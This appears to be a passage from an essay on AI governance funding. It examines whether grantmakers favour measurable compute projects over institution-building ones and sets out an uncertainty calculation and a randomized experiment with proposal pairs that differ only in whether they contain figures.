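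Precise measurement is also of limited help to a funder, because she still has to judge how much a change in compute, or in a regulator's capacity, would change the risk. Suppose that judgement could be wrong by a factor of 10 in both cases. Researchers know the amount of compute to within a factor of 1.5, but the regulator's capacity only to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 10.4 for compute and 12.8 for the regulator.

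On those figures, better counting gives the compute project only a slight advantage. A funder who strongly preferred it because its graph is more exact would be showing the bias that critics describe.

### Separating measurability from the other causes

A test of whether funders favor measurable projects would have to vary how measurable a project looks and keep everything else the same. Comparing compute grants with grants for institutions can't settle the question, because the projects also differ in legal status, political risk, chances of success and reviewers.

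It would be better to start with old applications. Coefficient Giving's governance programme took proposals on compute governance, law and international agreements through the same process. Researchers with access to the files could compare proposals on the same subject, from groups with the same legal status and assessed by the same reviewer, to see whether those with countable goals were funded more often. This comparison could mislead, because better organised applicants may be more likely to set countable goals.

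An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers would write a set of proposals, half about compute and half about institutions, and make two versions of each. Both versions would describe the same team, budget, activities, legal status and political risk. One would contain figures, such as the number of officials a training course will reach or the number of chips a register will cover, and the other would describe the plan just as carefully in words. Independent experts would check beforehand that the figures gave no extra reason to expect success. Grantmakers would then rate the proposals, seeing a randomly chosen version of each.

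If measurability itself attracts funders, the versions with figures should get higher ratings on both subjects. If proposals about compute do better whether or not they include figures, funders must like compute for some other reason, such as a belief that governments can control it. If ratings depend mainly on whether the reviewer has worked in politics, that would support Green-Lowe.

The experiment would be small enough to run. The main funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* have about 110 staff in total. If 50 of them each rated ten proposals on a ten-point scale, five with figures and five without, and ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference in mean ratings would be about 0.18 points. A bias of half a point would then be clearly detectable.

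Reviewers may behave differently when no money is at stake, so a funder could repeat the test on real applications. Each applicant would describe the same plan twice, once with figures and once without. The funder would randomly choose which version each reviewer reads first, and the reviewer would rate it before seeing the other.
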